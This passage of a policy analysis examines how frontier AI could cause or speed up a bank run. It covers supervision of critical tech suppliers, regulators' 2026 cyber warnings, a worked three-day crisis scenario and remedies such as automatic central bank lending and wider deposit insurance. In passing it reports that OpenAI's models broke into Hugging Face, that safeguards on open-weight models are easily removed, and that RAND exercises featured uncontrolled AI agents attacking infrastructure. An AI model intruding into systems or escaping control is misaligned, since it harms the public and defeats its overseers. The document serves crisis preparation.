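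They named the first 19 suppliers in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the data provider Bloomberg, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) also lists IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services.

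In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies to designate after consulting them and the regulators. Its first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee only the services from these companies that the financial system depends on, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). As in the United States, financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

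UK regulators can make rules for these suppliers and enforce them. EU regulators can demand information, inspect a supplier and issue non-binding recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €365 billion, that is up to €10 million a day. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service, but this is hard to do when hundreds of banks use the supplier and cannot quickly replace it.

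Another difficulty is that critical suppliers may be run from abroad. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. The UK may have the same problem because its four designated companies all have American parents, which may employ the engineers who could fix a failure. In January 2026 British and European regulators agreed to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, which should at least reduce duplicate requests.

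Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. EU officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but officials gave no timetable. The designations may already cover some AI services, because Google develops its own models and the large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models.

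Kerbl doubts that dependence on a few AI suppliers threatens financial stability. He points out that the number of developers is large and growing, and that if suppliers used their market power to charge banks more, consumers would suffer but the financial system would not. This is a good answer to worries about price but a weaker one to worries about outages. If a bank's fraud checks rely on one model and it stops working, the bank can't safely switch to another within hours unless it has already tested the replacement. Designating the developer would let regulators check its plans for such a failure.

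Both regimes concern services to financial firms. An assistant that moves money for depositors would normally fall outside them, however many customers used it.

### The warnings of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the Bank of England both published warnings about frontier AI. The ESRB had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

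The formal *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) is mostly about how little time banks may have to repair software flaws before attackers can use them. Researchers who find a flaw often give the supplier 90 days to repair it before they publish. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. If models find many serious flaws at once, a bank may have to leave some unrepaired or install repairs it has not properly tested.

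The ESRB also worried about unequal access to new AI models. Most leading AI developers are outside the EU, and attackers can adopt new models faster than banks, which must follow rules and keep their services running. Smaller banks have fewer specialists, and a weak bank could endanger others connected to it. The ESRB wanted EU countries to get timely access to new models, and warned that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would fragment Europe's financial market.

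The ESRB cannot give orders to banks, but its members include the ECB and national supervisors, which can. It asked them to reflect the warning in their work. The ECB, for example, ordered large banks to submit plans by 31 October. On 31 July the three authorities that run the DORA regime called for a consistent, risk-based approach to supervising the same dangers across banking, insurance and markets, according to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026).

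In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England set out three ways the cyber threat could develop:

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Banks and suppliers repair flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant repairs cause strain and some outages |
| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but smaller suppliers and other industries lag behind | A failure at a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once |
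| Worst case | Attackers gain strong models quickly and firms adapt too slowly | Attacks disrupt payments and trading across the system |

The Bank of England did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It expected much more frequent repairs in all three, which would make operational mistakes more likely even if the defence succeeded.

The Bank of England was more cautious than the ESRB, which described models as already able to carry out full-scale attacks on their own. The Bank noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested models' hacking abilities on systems nobody was defending, so the tests did not show that models could reliably attack a well-protected bank without detection. It also warned that these limits might not last. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month, which suggests the ESRB's description was closer to the truth, though one intrusion does not show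 how a bank's defences would hold up.

The Bank of England also cited evidence that open-weight models are only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed models, and that users can often easily remove the open-weight models' safeguards.

The same report covered the risk of a slower crash. It described UK banks as well capitalised, but warned that several weaknesses could appear together, including high share prices, hedge fund borrowing and strain in private credit. The Bank of England kept the countercyclical buffer, a capital requirement for banks, at 2 percent, so it has room to cut it to zero again, as it did in March 2020.

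The evidence so far suggested that firms used more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance. Few had let them trade without a person in charge. Bank of England staff were studying AI trading and AI payments. In a project with the Bank for International Settlements, they were testing how language models behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

### What did Parliament want from the UK authorities?

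Months before these warnings, MPs on the Treasury Committee argued that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see" approach. They published their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January, almost a year after beginning their inquiry.

The FCA held that its existing rules were flexible enough to cover AI. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* gives the example of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and could lead them to be open about their use of AI. General rules don't go out of date with each new model, but a bank still has to guess how they apply to an agent that can move a customer's savings. The Committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance.

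The Bank of England replied that it was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. In May it joined the Treasury and the FCA in telling firms to plan for the risks from frontier AI models. In a joint statement, the three said the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported.

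The Committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July designations covered four cloud providers but no specialist AI developer. An outage in October 2025 had already shown how much British finance depended on a few cloud companies, which may be why the Treasury began with them.

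### What can international bodies do?

No international body can take over a bank or guarantee its deposits. The Financial Stability Board can agree common standards and check whether its members follow them, but members have no legal duty to comply. That is why, in his August letter, Bailey could only ask finance ministers to act.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses countries' financial systems and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, usually in return for changes in policy. It does not lend to commercial banks, and its loans take longer to arrange than a bank run lasts. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in early October 2008, but the IMF did not approve a $2.1 billion loan to the country until 19 November. About 230,000 people in Britain had savings with one of the three banks through its online branch, Icesave, and Iceland's deposit scheme could not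 pay them all. The British authorities paid these savers in full and spent years recovering the money.

Central banks can act faster when banks need foreign currency. Many banks outside the United States take deposits in dollars, and their own central banks cannot create dollars to cover withdrawals. The Federal Reserve therefore keeps standing swap lines with the ECB, the Bank of England and the central banks of Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

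Suppose a British bank needs $10 billion and a pound is worth $1.25. The Bank of England gives the Federal Reserve £8 billion in exchange for $10 billion, and both agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The Bank of England lends the dollars to the British bank against collateral. When the swap ends, the Bank of England returns the dollars with interest and gets its £8 billion back. If the British bank fails to repay, the Bank of England bears any loss and the Federal Reserve still gets its dollars.

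On Sunday 19 March 2023, while Swiss officials were arranging the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, the six central banks announced they would offer one-week dollar loans every day instead of once a week. The daily loans began the next morning. But swap lines work only while the Federal Reserve is willing to supply dollars.

A bank that operates in London, Frankfurt and New York would still need the three sets of authorities to agree on a plan. If one froze the bank's local business to protect depositors there, the rest of the group could fail. For this reason, senior US, UK and EU officials have rehearsed the failure of large international banks together, and authorities from all three held another joint exercise in April 2026. They did not disclose whether it included cyber risk.

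## How would the authorities act in the first three days?

A hypothetical US bank has $110 billion of assets and $100 billion of deposits, $60 billion of them uninsured. It has $8 billion in cash and can immediately borrow another $22 billion from the Federal Reserve against collateral it has already pledged. It is a national bank, so the OCC supervises it and would decide whether to close it.

At 8 a.m. Eastern time on a Friday, a forged video appears in which the bank's chief executive seems to admit that hackers have emptied customers' accounts. Half an hour later, the bank's app stops working. Companies use a separate payment system that still works, and at 9 a.m. they start moving their uninsured money to other banks, while savers with insured deposits leave their money where it is.

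The hypothetical bank's $30 billion would last about seven hours if customers withdrew it at the pace Silicon Valley Bank's customers requested withdrawals. They asked for $42 billion, which Axios' *The largest bank run in history* (2023) spread over ten hours, or $4.2 billion an hour (30 ÷ 4.2 = 7.1). If AI agents moved the money ten times as fast, it would last about 43 minutes.

| Event | At $4.2 billion an hour | At $42 billion an hour |
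|---|---|---|
| The bank has spent its cash | 10:54 a.m. | 9:11 a.m. |
| It has also spent its $22 billion loan | 4:09 p.m. | 9:43 a.m. |
| Companies have asked for all $60 billion of uninsured deposits | 11:17 p.m. | 10:26 a.m. |

The faster pace is an assumption, and no bank has experienced it. The slower pace would still be severe for a bank of this size, because ten hours of withdrawals at that rate would remove 42 percent of its deposits, compared with 25 percent at Silicon Valley Bank.

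The main decisions would fall to different people as the weekend went on:

| Period | What officials must know | Who decides | Who must consent | Who speaks to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | How fast money is leaving | The bank asks for its loan and the regional Federal Reserve Bank makes it | Nobody outside the Federal Reserve | The bank, then the FDIC about insured deposits |
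| First day | What other collateral the bank has, and whether its records are right | The Federal Reserve on more loans, the OCC on closure | Nobody outside those two agencies | The bank while it is open, the OCC and FDIC if it closes |
| First weekend | Whether other banks are in danger, and what each customer is owed | The FDIC on a sale or bridge bank, the Treasury Secretary on protecting uninsured deposits | For uninsured deposits, two-thirds of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards; the Secretary also consults the President | The Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC together |

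### The first hour

At 9 a.m., nobody knows whether the video and the outage have the same cause. A *Time* article quoted in a reprint of Cecchetti and Lumsdaine's *AI and Systemic Risk* argues that an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage at first, and that people might learn only later, if ever, that AI was involved.

The evidence would also be scattered. The bank would have records of failed logins and its cloud supplier records of unusual traffic, while the social media company could find out which accounts posted the video first. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes this kind of fragmented view of AI-assisted attacks and argues that the most serious gap is in evidence of how attackers actually misuse AI.

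The Federal Reserve can start lending without any of this evidence. Its staff can watch money leave through Fedwire, and it already holds the collateral for the first $22 billion. But the bank has to ask for the loan, and its managers may not accept that it is in trouble. In a review of its supervision of Signature Bank, the FDIC (2023) found that the bank's president was still dismissing examiners' worries about uninsured deposits at noon on Friday 10 March 2023. The run started that afternoon. If the managers of the hypothetical bank also waited until noon to borrow, the bank would already have been out of cash for an hour.

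The bank should deny the story in the video as soon as its staff have checked that the money is there. The FDIC can reassure insured customers even sooner. A quick answer could save the bank. If companies withdrew $4.2 billion in the first hour and half as much in each hour after that, the total would stay below $8.4 billion, and the bank would need to borrow only $400 million.

Officials should not yet say that the bank is solvent or that nobody has attacked it, because they do not know either.

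At the faster pace, the bank would run out of money before most of these people had joined the first conference call. Officials could then use only what was ready beforehand, in this case the $22 billion loan and the OCC's power to close the bank.

### Friday afternoon

At the slower pace, the bank can meet withdrawals until 4:09 p.m. By the time Fedwire closes at 7 p.m., companies will have asked to withdraw $42 billion, so the bank needs another $12 billion to reach the weekend. The Federal Reserve has to find acceptable collateral before lending it.

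Signature had great trouble with this step. Customers asked to withdraw 20 percent of its deposits on 10 March, and the FDIC found that managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow. They also approached the Federal Home Loan Bank of New York, a lender owned by its member banks, too late in the day to draw on their credit line. That lender already had a claim on some of Signature's assets but agreed to let the Federal Reserve's claim come first, and Signature got its loan just before the Federal Reserve's wire room closed. The bank had not arranged beforehand to post enough assets with lenders of last resort, according to Axios' *Signature Bank had liquidity problems years before collapse, regulator says* (2023).

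A bank may also have assets that nobody will lend against quickly. Signature had lent billions of dollars to private equity funds and spent months trying to pledge those loans to the New York Fed, which found them ineligible because many of the funds had foreign investors. Signature's managers were still counting the loans as possible collateral hours before the bank failed.

While the Federal Reserve looks for collateral, the OCC and FDIC have to prepare for a closure they may not need. They should also call the Treasury Secretary early on Friday, in case the uninsured deposits need protecting.

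### Should they lend to the bank or close it?

The bank's records show $110 billion of assets and $100 billion of deposits, which leaves $10 billion of capital. If the records are accurate, the bank is illiquid but solvent, and a loan could save it. But an attacker may have altered the records or hidden a theft.

Records can also be wrong without an attack. In February 2023 Signature had to make a correction of several billion dollars to the amount of securities it had reported pledging to lenders. The FDIC found that the bank still had the figure wrong during its final weekend and produced an accurate one only on the day it failed. Examiners' ratings were also unreliable. The FDIC rated Signature's overall condition satisfactory until 11 March, the day before the bank closed, when it lowered the rating to the worst possible.

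Suppose the hypothetical bank's assets are worth less than its records show. If the OCC closes it before anyone withdraws, insured and uninsured depositors share the loss in proportion to their deposits, and the FDIC covers the insured depositors' share. If the Federal Reserve first lends the bank enough to repay all the uninsured depositors, the Fed recovers its loan from the collateral, and the FDIC bears the whole loss.

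| True value of the assets | FDIC's loss if the bank closes before the run | FDIC's loss if all uninsured depositors leave first |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $98 billion | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |
| $80 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion |

These figures leave out the cost of selling the assets, which is the main reason not to close a sound bank. If the FDIC had to sell everything except the cash at a 15 percent discount, a bank with $110 billion of assets would be $5.3 billion short of what it owed depositors. Lending to an insolvent bank becomes more costly as the hidden loss grows, so officials need at least a rough idea of how large it could be.

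The authorities can start with records that the attacker probably could not reach. The Federal Reserve keeps electronic records of who holds US government bonds, so its staff can confirm the bank's holdings without using the bank's computers. The bank's loans to small businesses may be recorded only in its own files. The Federal Reserve can therefore lend against the bonds first, and wait to lend against the business loans until somebody has compared the files with an older copy. This protects the Federal Reserve better than it protects the FDIC, because assets that secure the Federal Reserve's loan are not available to repay the depositors who stay.

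If the bank still cannot show what it owns and owes by Friday evening, the OCC has good reason to close it, even though it may be solvent. The New York State Department of Financial Services faced a similar choice over Signature Bank in 2023. The FDIC estimated that, by Sunday afternoon, Signature faced up to $7.9 billion of payments the next day and could raise at most $3 billion. The department closed the bank that evening. A department spokesperson said Signature had failed to provide "reliable and consistent data" (American Banker, *Signature Bank was seized after leaders caused 'crisis of confidence'*, 2023). The department also said the bank lacked a credible plan for finding enough cash to open on Monday (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2023).

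### The first weekend

Suppose the OCC closes the bank on Friday evening. The FDIC takes charge and looks for a buyer, while officials decide whether to protect the $60 billion of uninsured deposits, or whatever is left of them. The audit office that works for Congress, GAO, published a timeline of how officials made the same decision about Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Staff began coordinating on a recommendation on Saturday, and the formal steps followed on Sunday 12 March 2023:

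| Eastern time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | Treasury Secretary Yellen says on television that regulators are working on depositors' concerns |
| 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets and approves the recommendation |
| 5:00 to 5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves it |
| 5:56 p.m. | Yellen gives her approval |
| 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce the decision |
| 7:30 p.m. | The Financial Stability Oversight Council meets to hear what they have done |

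The announcement came four and three-quarter hours after the Federal Reserve Board met, even though everyone agreed and staff had already drafted the papers. At $42 billion an hour, customers of another bank like the hypothetical one could have asked to withdraw all their uninsured money in less than a third of that time.

Staff collected evidence of economic harm to support the decision. Several companies had missed payroll, and some had sold their claims on uninsured deposits for 90 cents on the dollar to raise cash. The same kind of evidence would be enough after an AI-assisted attack, so the boards could vote before anyone knew who had made the video.

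A buyer would be harder to find than in 2023. The FDIC began marketing Silicon Valley Bank at 8:15 p.m. on Saturday and wanted bids by the next afternoon. The bank had filed a plan for its own failure three months earlier, but FDIC staff told GAO that the plan named no possible buyers. Signature Bank had not yet filed a plan. Bidders for the hypothetical bank would have the same short deadline and would also have to worry about connecting the bank's computers to their own.

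If nobody buys the failed bank, the FDIC can open a bridge bank on Monday. Even if the government guarantees every deposit, the FDIC still has to know how much each customer has. If it trusts only a copy of the records from Wednesday, it could pay part of each balance on Monday and settle the rest later. A company with $2 million in that copy could get its insured $250,000 and half of the rest, or $1.125 million in all. That would probably cover its wages while accountants checked Thursday's and Friday's payments. The FDIC had planned an advance payment to Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors before the government decided to protect them in full.

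### Who else would have to help?

Financial authorities would have to rely on other agencies and private companies to restore the app, trace the attacker and remove the video, and could compel only some of them to act.

| Who can help | When officials need them | What they can do | Request or legal order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency | First hour | Help the bank contain an attack and warn other firms | CISA offers help, which a private bank can refuse |
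| FBI and federal prosecutors | First hour | Trace stolen money and identify the attacker | They can demand evidence with subpoenas, warrants and other court orders |
| Cloud and software suppliers | First hour | Restore service and recover clean data | The bank relies on its contract; its regulator has some direct power over services done for banks |
| Social media companies | First hour | Label or remove the video and suspend fake accounts | Usually a request |
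| AI developers | First day | Correct assistants that repeat the story and block the attacker's accounts | Usually a request, though prosecutors can demand records |
| AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models | First weekend | Help work out whether a model made the attack possible and could do it again | They give advice and cannot order a bank or developer to act |

The FDIC can tell a social media company that the video is forged and ask it to act, but may not threaten the company. In *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 case about a New York financial regulator, the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Prosecutors could later charge the forger with fraud, but not in time to stop the withdrawals.

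Law enforcement can act faster to save evidence. The FBI can formally require an email, cloud or social media company to preserve existing records for 90 days while prosecutors seek a warrant or court order. The FBI should send these requests in the first hour, since the attacker may be deleting accounts.

An AI developer could help most if its assistant were telling customers to leave the bank or moving their money for them, because the developer could correct the assistant for everyone at once. Officials could ask for this on Friday morning, but they would need to show the company why the story was false. A company that changed its assistant's advice at a government's request might also have to explain itself later to customers who lost money. If the attacker used an open-weight model on private computers, no developer could switch it off.

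### What RAND's exercises suggest about coordination

RAND, a US research organisation, has run exercises to test how officials and policy experts might handle AI emergencies. The exercises involved cyberattacks and other threats, but none of those described here simulated a bank run. They are more useful for judging how well different agencies would work together than what banks or depositors would do.

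Three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France come closest to this case. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. A rival open-weight model with equivalent capabilities then appeared, and the officials lost their influence over the first developer. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on the developer for information about its model.

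Financial authorities would have an advantage over cyber agencies because they can act on the amount of money leaving a bank. The Federal Reserve can lend without first deciding whether an incident is a national AI crisis, while cyber agencies might have to decide that if they must choose between helping the bank and helping a hospital.

In its US "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) series, RAND asks players to advise the President after a crisis involving very advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure such as power and water systems. A week later in the story, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of exercises, about an AI-generated virus.

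In the cyberattack exercises, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but wanted China's help against a rogue AI. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. For the bank, such steps include lending against good collateral, preserving evidence and reassuring insured depositors. They do not include blaming a foreign government on Friday, since a mistaken accusation could spread the panic.

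Players in all four exercises wanted backups for critical systems, including finance. Those who discussed the public agreed that the government needed a messaging plan but disagreed about what to ask people to do. Shamir and colleagues reported that participants in the European exercises found specific, practical information for those most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. For this bank, that means telling companies which payments will go through on Monday.

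The American evidence has limits. About two-thirds of the 50 or so players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. RAND invited serving officials from the Treasury and several other departments, but its list does not include the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, which would make most of the decisions in a bank run. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation, so players may have called for new plans partly because they knew little about existing ones.

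### What if one supplier brought down several banks?

Suppose the outage began at a software supplier that keeps customer accounts for five banks like this one. Two are national banks and the other three have charters from different states. At the slower pace, each still has about seven hours, but together they need $60 billion in extra loans to reach Friday evening. The OCC and three state regulators would have to decide whether to close the banks while the Federal Reserve checked five sets of collateral. The FDIC might have to find five buyers, and some of the most likely buyers might use the same supplier.

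The technical problem could be easier to solve, because one repair might restore all five banks. Officials should speak to the supplier's engineers before deciding that any of the banks has failed, and publicly explain the shared cause as soon as they confirm it. Otherwise customers may think five banks have lost their money. FBIIC, the committee of financial regulators that coordinates on cyberattacks, could make sure the regulators all had the same information. But no single US financial regulator is in charge of the supplier, and other banks would want proof that its systems were clean before they reconnected to it.

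If many banks were under strain, the Federal Reserve would have a stronger case for a broad emergency lending programme, which would need the Treasury Secretary's approval. The programme it created in March 2023 lent for up to a year against government-backed bonds at their face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for only $85. Banks had borrowed $79 billion through the programme by 5 April 2023, according to GAO. But borrowers had to be in generally sound condition, and a bank with unreliable records might be unable to show that it was.

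### What if the run spread abroad?

Suppose instead that only the first bank is in trouble, but it owns a British subsidiary with £10 billion of deposits. Companies start withdrawing at 9 a.m. on Friday in New York, which is 2 p.m. in London, so British customers have the rest of the afternoon to move their money. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that on 10 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary withdrew £3 billion of its £10 billion of deposits, even though it was legally separate from the American bank.

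The Bank of England would need to know how much cash the subsidiary kept with its American parent, because the OCC could make that money unavailable by closing the parent. It would also need to know whether the two companies shared the computers that had failed. The OCC does not need British consent to close the parent, but it should warn the Bank of England first. The Bank of England could then lend to the subsidiary, look for a buyer or prepare to take it over, consulting the UK Treasury where the law requires it.

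The two governments would also have to plan their announcements together. When US officials announced on a Sunday evening in March 2023 that they would protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, it was after 10 p.m. in London, and customers of the British subsidiary still did not know whether they could get their money in the morning. In Tokyo it was already 7:15 a.m. on Monday, less than two hours before the stock market opened, so authorities dealing with a global bank would have less time than a full weekend in Washington.

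Participants in RAND's European exercises found that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis, and debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely. Central banks already have swap lines for supplying dollars and are used to calling one another at weekends. Cyber agencies might be slower to share details of the attack, because publicity could help the attacker escape or show others how to repeat it. A European central bank could therefore have dollars ready for its banks on Monday morning but not know whether they could safely reconnect to the American bank.

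## Which preparations would work at machine speed?

If AI agents withdrew money at the faster pace, the hypothetical bank's $30 billion would last 43 minutes. A preparation can help at that speed only if it puts money in place beforehand, gives depositors less reason to leave, or slows withdrawals.

In early December 2026 some of these preparations were in use and others existed only on paper:

| Preparation | Who could adopt it | Status |
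|---|---|---|
| Pledging collateral early and testing loans | Banks and central banks | In use, but amounts vary by bank |
| Automatic emergency loans | Central banks | Proposal |
| Higher deposit insurance for payment accounts | Congress and the FDIC | Bills introduced in March 2026 |
| Blocking outside AI agents | Banks | In use at some of the largest US banks |
| Verified identity and consent for agents | Banks, AI companies and regulators | In development |
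| Market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Market regulators and exchanges | Under study |
| Supervisors' own AI | Central banks and regulators | In use for limited tasks |
| Direct links between regulators' and banks' AI | Regulators and banks | Proposal |
| Register of AI use | Regulators | Proposal, though surveys exist |
| Stress tests with AI scenarios | Central banks and regulators | Planned in the UK |

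### Money that is ready before a run

Regulators already require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The international version of this rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, assumes that companies withdraw about 40 percent of the uninsured deposits they do not need for everyday payments. For the hypothetical bank, that is at most $24 billion of its $60 billion, so the bank would probably pass if its pledged collateral consisted of government bonds. It would still run out of money before 10 a.m. on the first day, because the rule assumes the withdrawals are spread over 30 days.

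The bank would need another $30 billion to cover all its uninsured deposits. It could hold this as cash, but if loans earned 2 percentage points more than cash, it would give up $600 million a year. It would also have $30 billion less to lend. Krogstrup and colleagues raise this objection to making banks back their deposits with safe, liquid assets.

Pledging existing loans to the central bank costs much less. If the Federal Reserve lent 70 cents on each dollar of business loans, the bank would have to pledge about $43 billion of them, and the businesses would keep their loans. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in 2016 that banks pledge enough collateral to cover everything that depositors and other short-term lenders could withdraw within a year.

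If a bank pledges loans as collateral before a crisis, central bank staff can check them without rushing and before an attacker can alter the records. Signature Bank tried for months before learning that the New York Fed would not accept its loans to private equity funds. A bank that learns this in a calm year can pledge something else. Banks should also borrow a small amount occasionally to make sure that their staff know the procedure and the money arrives. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had not tested its access to the discount window in 2022.

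Banks often avoid central bank loans because depositors may take them as a sign of trouble, as Northern Rock's customers did. If regulators required every bank to pledge collateral and take test loans, these steps would reveal nothing about any one bank. A large loan in a crisis could still frighten people if news of it leaked.

Ready money is also of little use to a bank whose computers are down. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's Sintra forum, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether banks need a way to take over one another's basic functions during a cyberattack. She gave the example of Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022, when Russian attacks were causing blackouts. US banks already have a scheme, Sheltered Harbor, for storing protected copies of customers' account data every night. If customers could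 still pay their bills through another bank, they would have less reason to empty their accounts once service returned. But the second bank would need to trust the copied balances, and somebody would have to cover its losses if they were wrong.

### Should emergency loans start automatically?

Central banks usually want to decide on emergency help case by case. Danielsson and Uthemann think this could be too slow in a crisis that AI speeds up. They propose facilities that lend automatically when a preset condition is met.

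They also expect certainty to discourage runs. If the central bank has publicly committed to step in after prices fall by a given amount, AI systems gain nothing from joining a sell-off that pays only if prices fall further. Officials prefer not to say in advance when they would step in, and often do not know themselves. AI systems cannot learn from past data what officials would do, but they could plan around a published rule.

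The Federal Reserve could commit in advance to lend to any bank that loses, for example, 10 percent of its deposits within an hour. It could see the payments leaving through Fedwire and lend at once against collateral the bank had already pledged. The advance commitment would be necessary because the Federal Reserve's current rules do not entitle any bank to a loan.

Something similar already happens on a small scale in the euro area. If a bank ends the day with its central bank account overdrawn, it automatically gets an overnight loan against its collateral. Australia went further between 2015 and 2022, when its central bank charged commercial banks an annual fee for a commitment to lend them set amounts against agreed assets. But the central bank would lend only if satisfied that the bank's assets exceeded its debts, which is hard to check in minutes.

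Suppose again that the hypothetical bank's assets are really worth $80 billion. The FDIC then loses $8 billion if the OCC closes the bank before the run, and $20 billion if all the uninsured depositors leave first. If the bank pays out $30 billion using its cash and an automatic loan capped at $22 billion, it has $50 billion of assets left for $70 billion of deposits, and the FDIC loses about $11.4 billion.

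A cap on automatic lending limits the cost of lending to an insolvent bank, but it also makes the lending less effective at deterring a run. If everyone knows that the bank can pay out only half of its uninsured deposits, every company wants to withdraw before the money runs out. Automatic lending would prevent this rush only if the bank had pledged enough collateral to cover nearly all the money that depositors could withdraw.

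Banks that know they can borrow from the central bank if things go wrong may also be tempted to take more risk. Krogstrup and colleagues add that easier access to these loans could disrupt lending between banks. The central bank can charge an annual fee, as Australia did, so that banks pay for the protection in good years too. It can also lend less against riskier assets.

Someone might trigger the loan on purpose. Depositors would gain little, because the bank receives the loan and has to repay it. A thief who controlled the bank's payment system could gain much more, since his transfers could trigger a loan that gave him more money to steal. In financial markets, traders could push prices down to the level at which the central bank had promised to step in, then profit from the rebound.

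The central bank could require several warning signs before an automatic loan starts and let a duty officer stop it. The money would go out unless the officer objected, which is faster than waiting for approval. Automatic lending looks workable with these safeguards if staff have already checked the collateral, but it is much harder to justify for a bank that has run out of such collateral.

### Would wider deposit insurance prevent a run?

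Insurance works at any speed because an insured depositor's agent has little reason to move the money. In March 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill to raise the insurance limit on accounts that pay no interest, which many companies use for wages and bills. The U.S. Senate's *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026) would have the FDIC set a new limit for these accounts between the present $250,000 and $5 million. Credit unions would get the same limit, but subsidiaries of the largest, globally important US banks and US branches of foreign banks would not.

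A company with $2 million in its payroll account has $1.75 million at risk today, and the bill could reduce that to zero. Small businesses like this one are probably among the depositors whose withdrawals AI agents would speed up most.

The bill would have done much less to stop the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Its ten largest depositors reportedly had about $13 billion there, an average of $1.3 billion each. A $5 million limit would have covered less than half of 1 percent of that.

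Agents could also undermine the bill in normal times. It covers only accounts that pay no interest, and an agent looking for a better return would probably empty those first. Companies that kept their money in these accounts would be safer, but banks might have fewer such deposits than Congress expected.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what deposit insurance reform would cost. The campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New Proposal Raises Price Tag for Deposit Insurance Reform Rises to $42B* estimates that an earlier version, with a $10 million limit, would cost up to $42 billion. The first version had a $20 million limit, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*. Orrick's *U.S. House financial services committee holds hearing on deposit insurance* (2025) reports that several members at a November 2025 hearing questioned whether the FDIC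 had enough data to support reform. The House Financial Services Committee (2025) then wrote to the FDIC that banks' reports did not show how much uninsured money was in accounts that paid no interest, or how much of it belonged to companies.

The cost of a rescue can be uncertain even after the rescue. As of March 2024, the FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature would cost $19.2 billion. The estimate later fell to $16.7 billion, and in December 2025 FDIC staff recommended charging banks less so that the total collected would match the estimated loss.

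The new bill would delay part of the cost. The FDIC's fund must normally hold at least 1.35 percent of insured deposits. If the bill insured another $1 trillion (an illustrative figure), the fund would need $13.5 billion more. The FDIC could phase the extra deposits into this calculation over ten years, although it would have to protect all of them from the start. During those years, banks with $10 billion or less in assets would be exempt from any increase in charges caused by the new coverage, so either larger banks would have to pay more or the fund would be smaller relative to the deposits it insures.

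The community banks' trade group, ICBA (2026), supports the bill. *Rep. Lucas and Sen. Hagerty Introduce the Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (Office of Rep. Frank Lucas, 2026) presents it as a way to strengthen financial stability and keep banks of all sizes supporting their local economies. According to Independent Banker's *House panel holds hearing on deposit insurance reform* (2025), French Hill, the Republican chair of the House committee, has said reform should also enforce market discipline and reduce moral hazard, meaning that depositors should still have a reason to avoid reckless banks.

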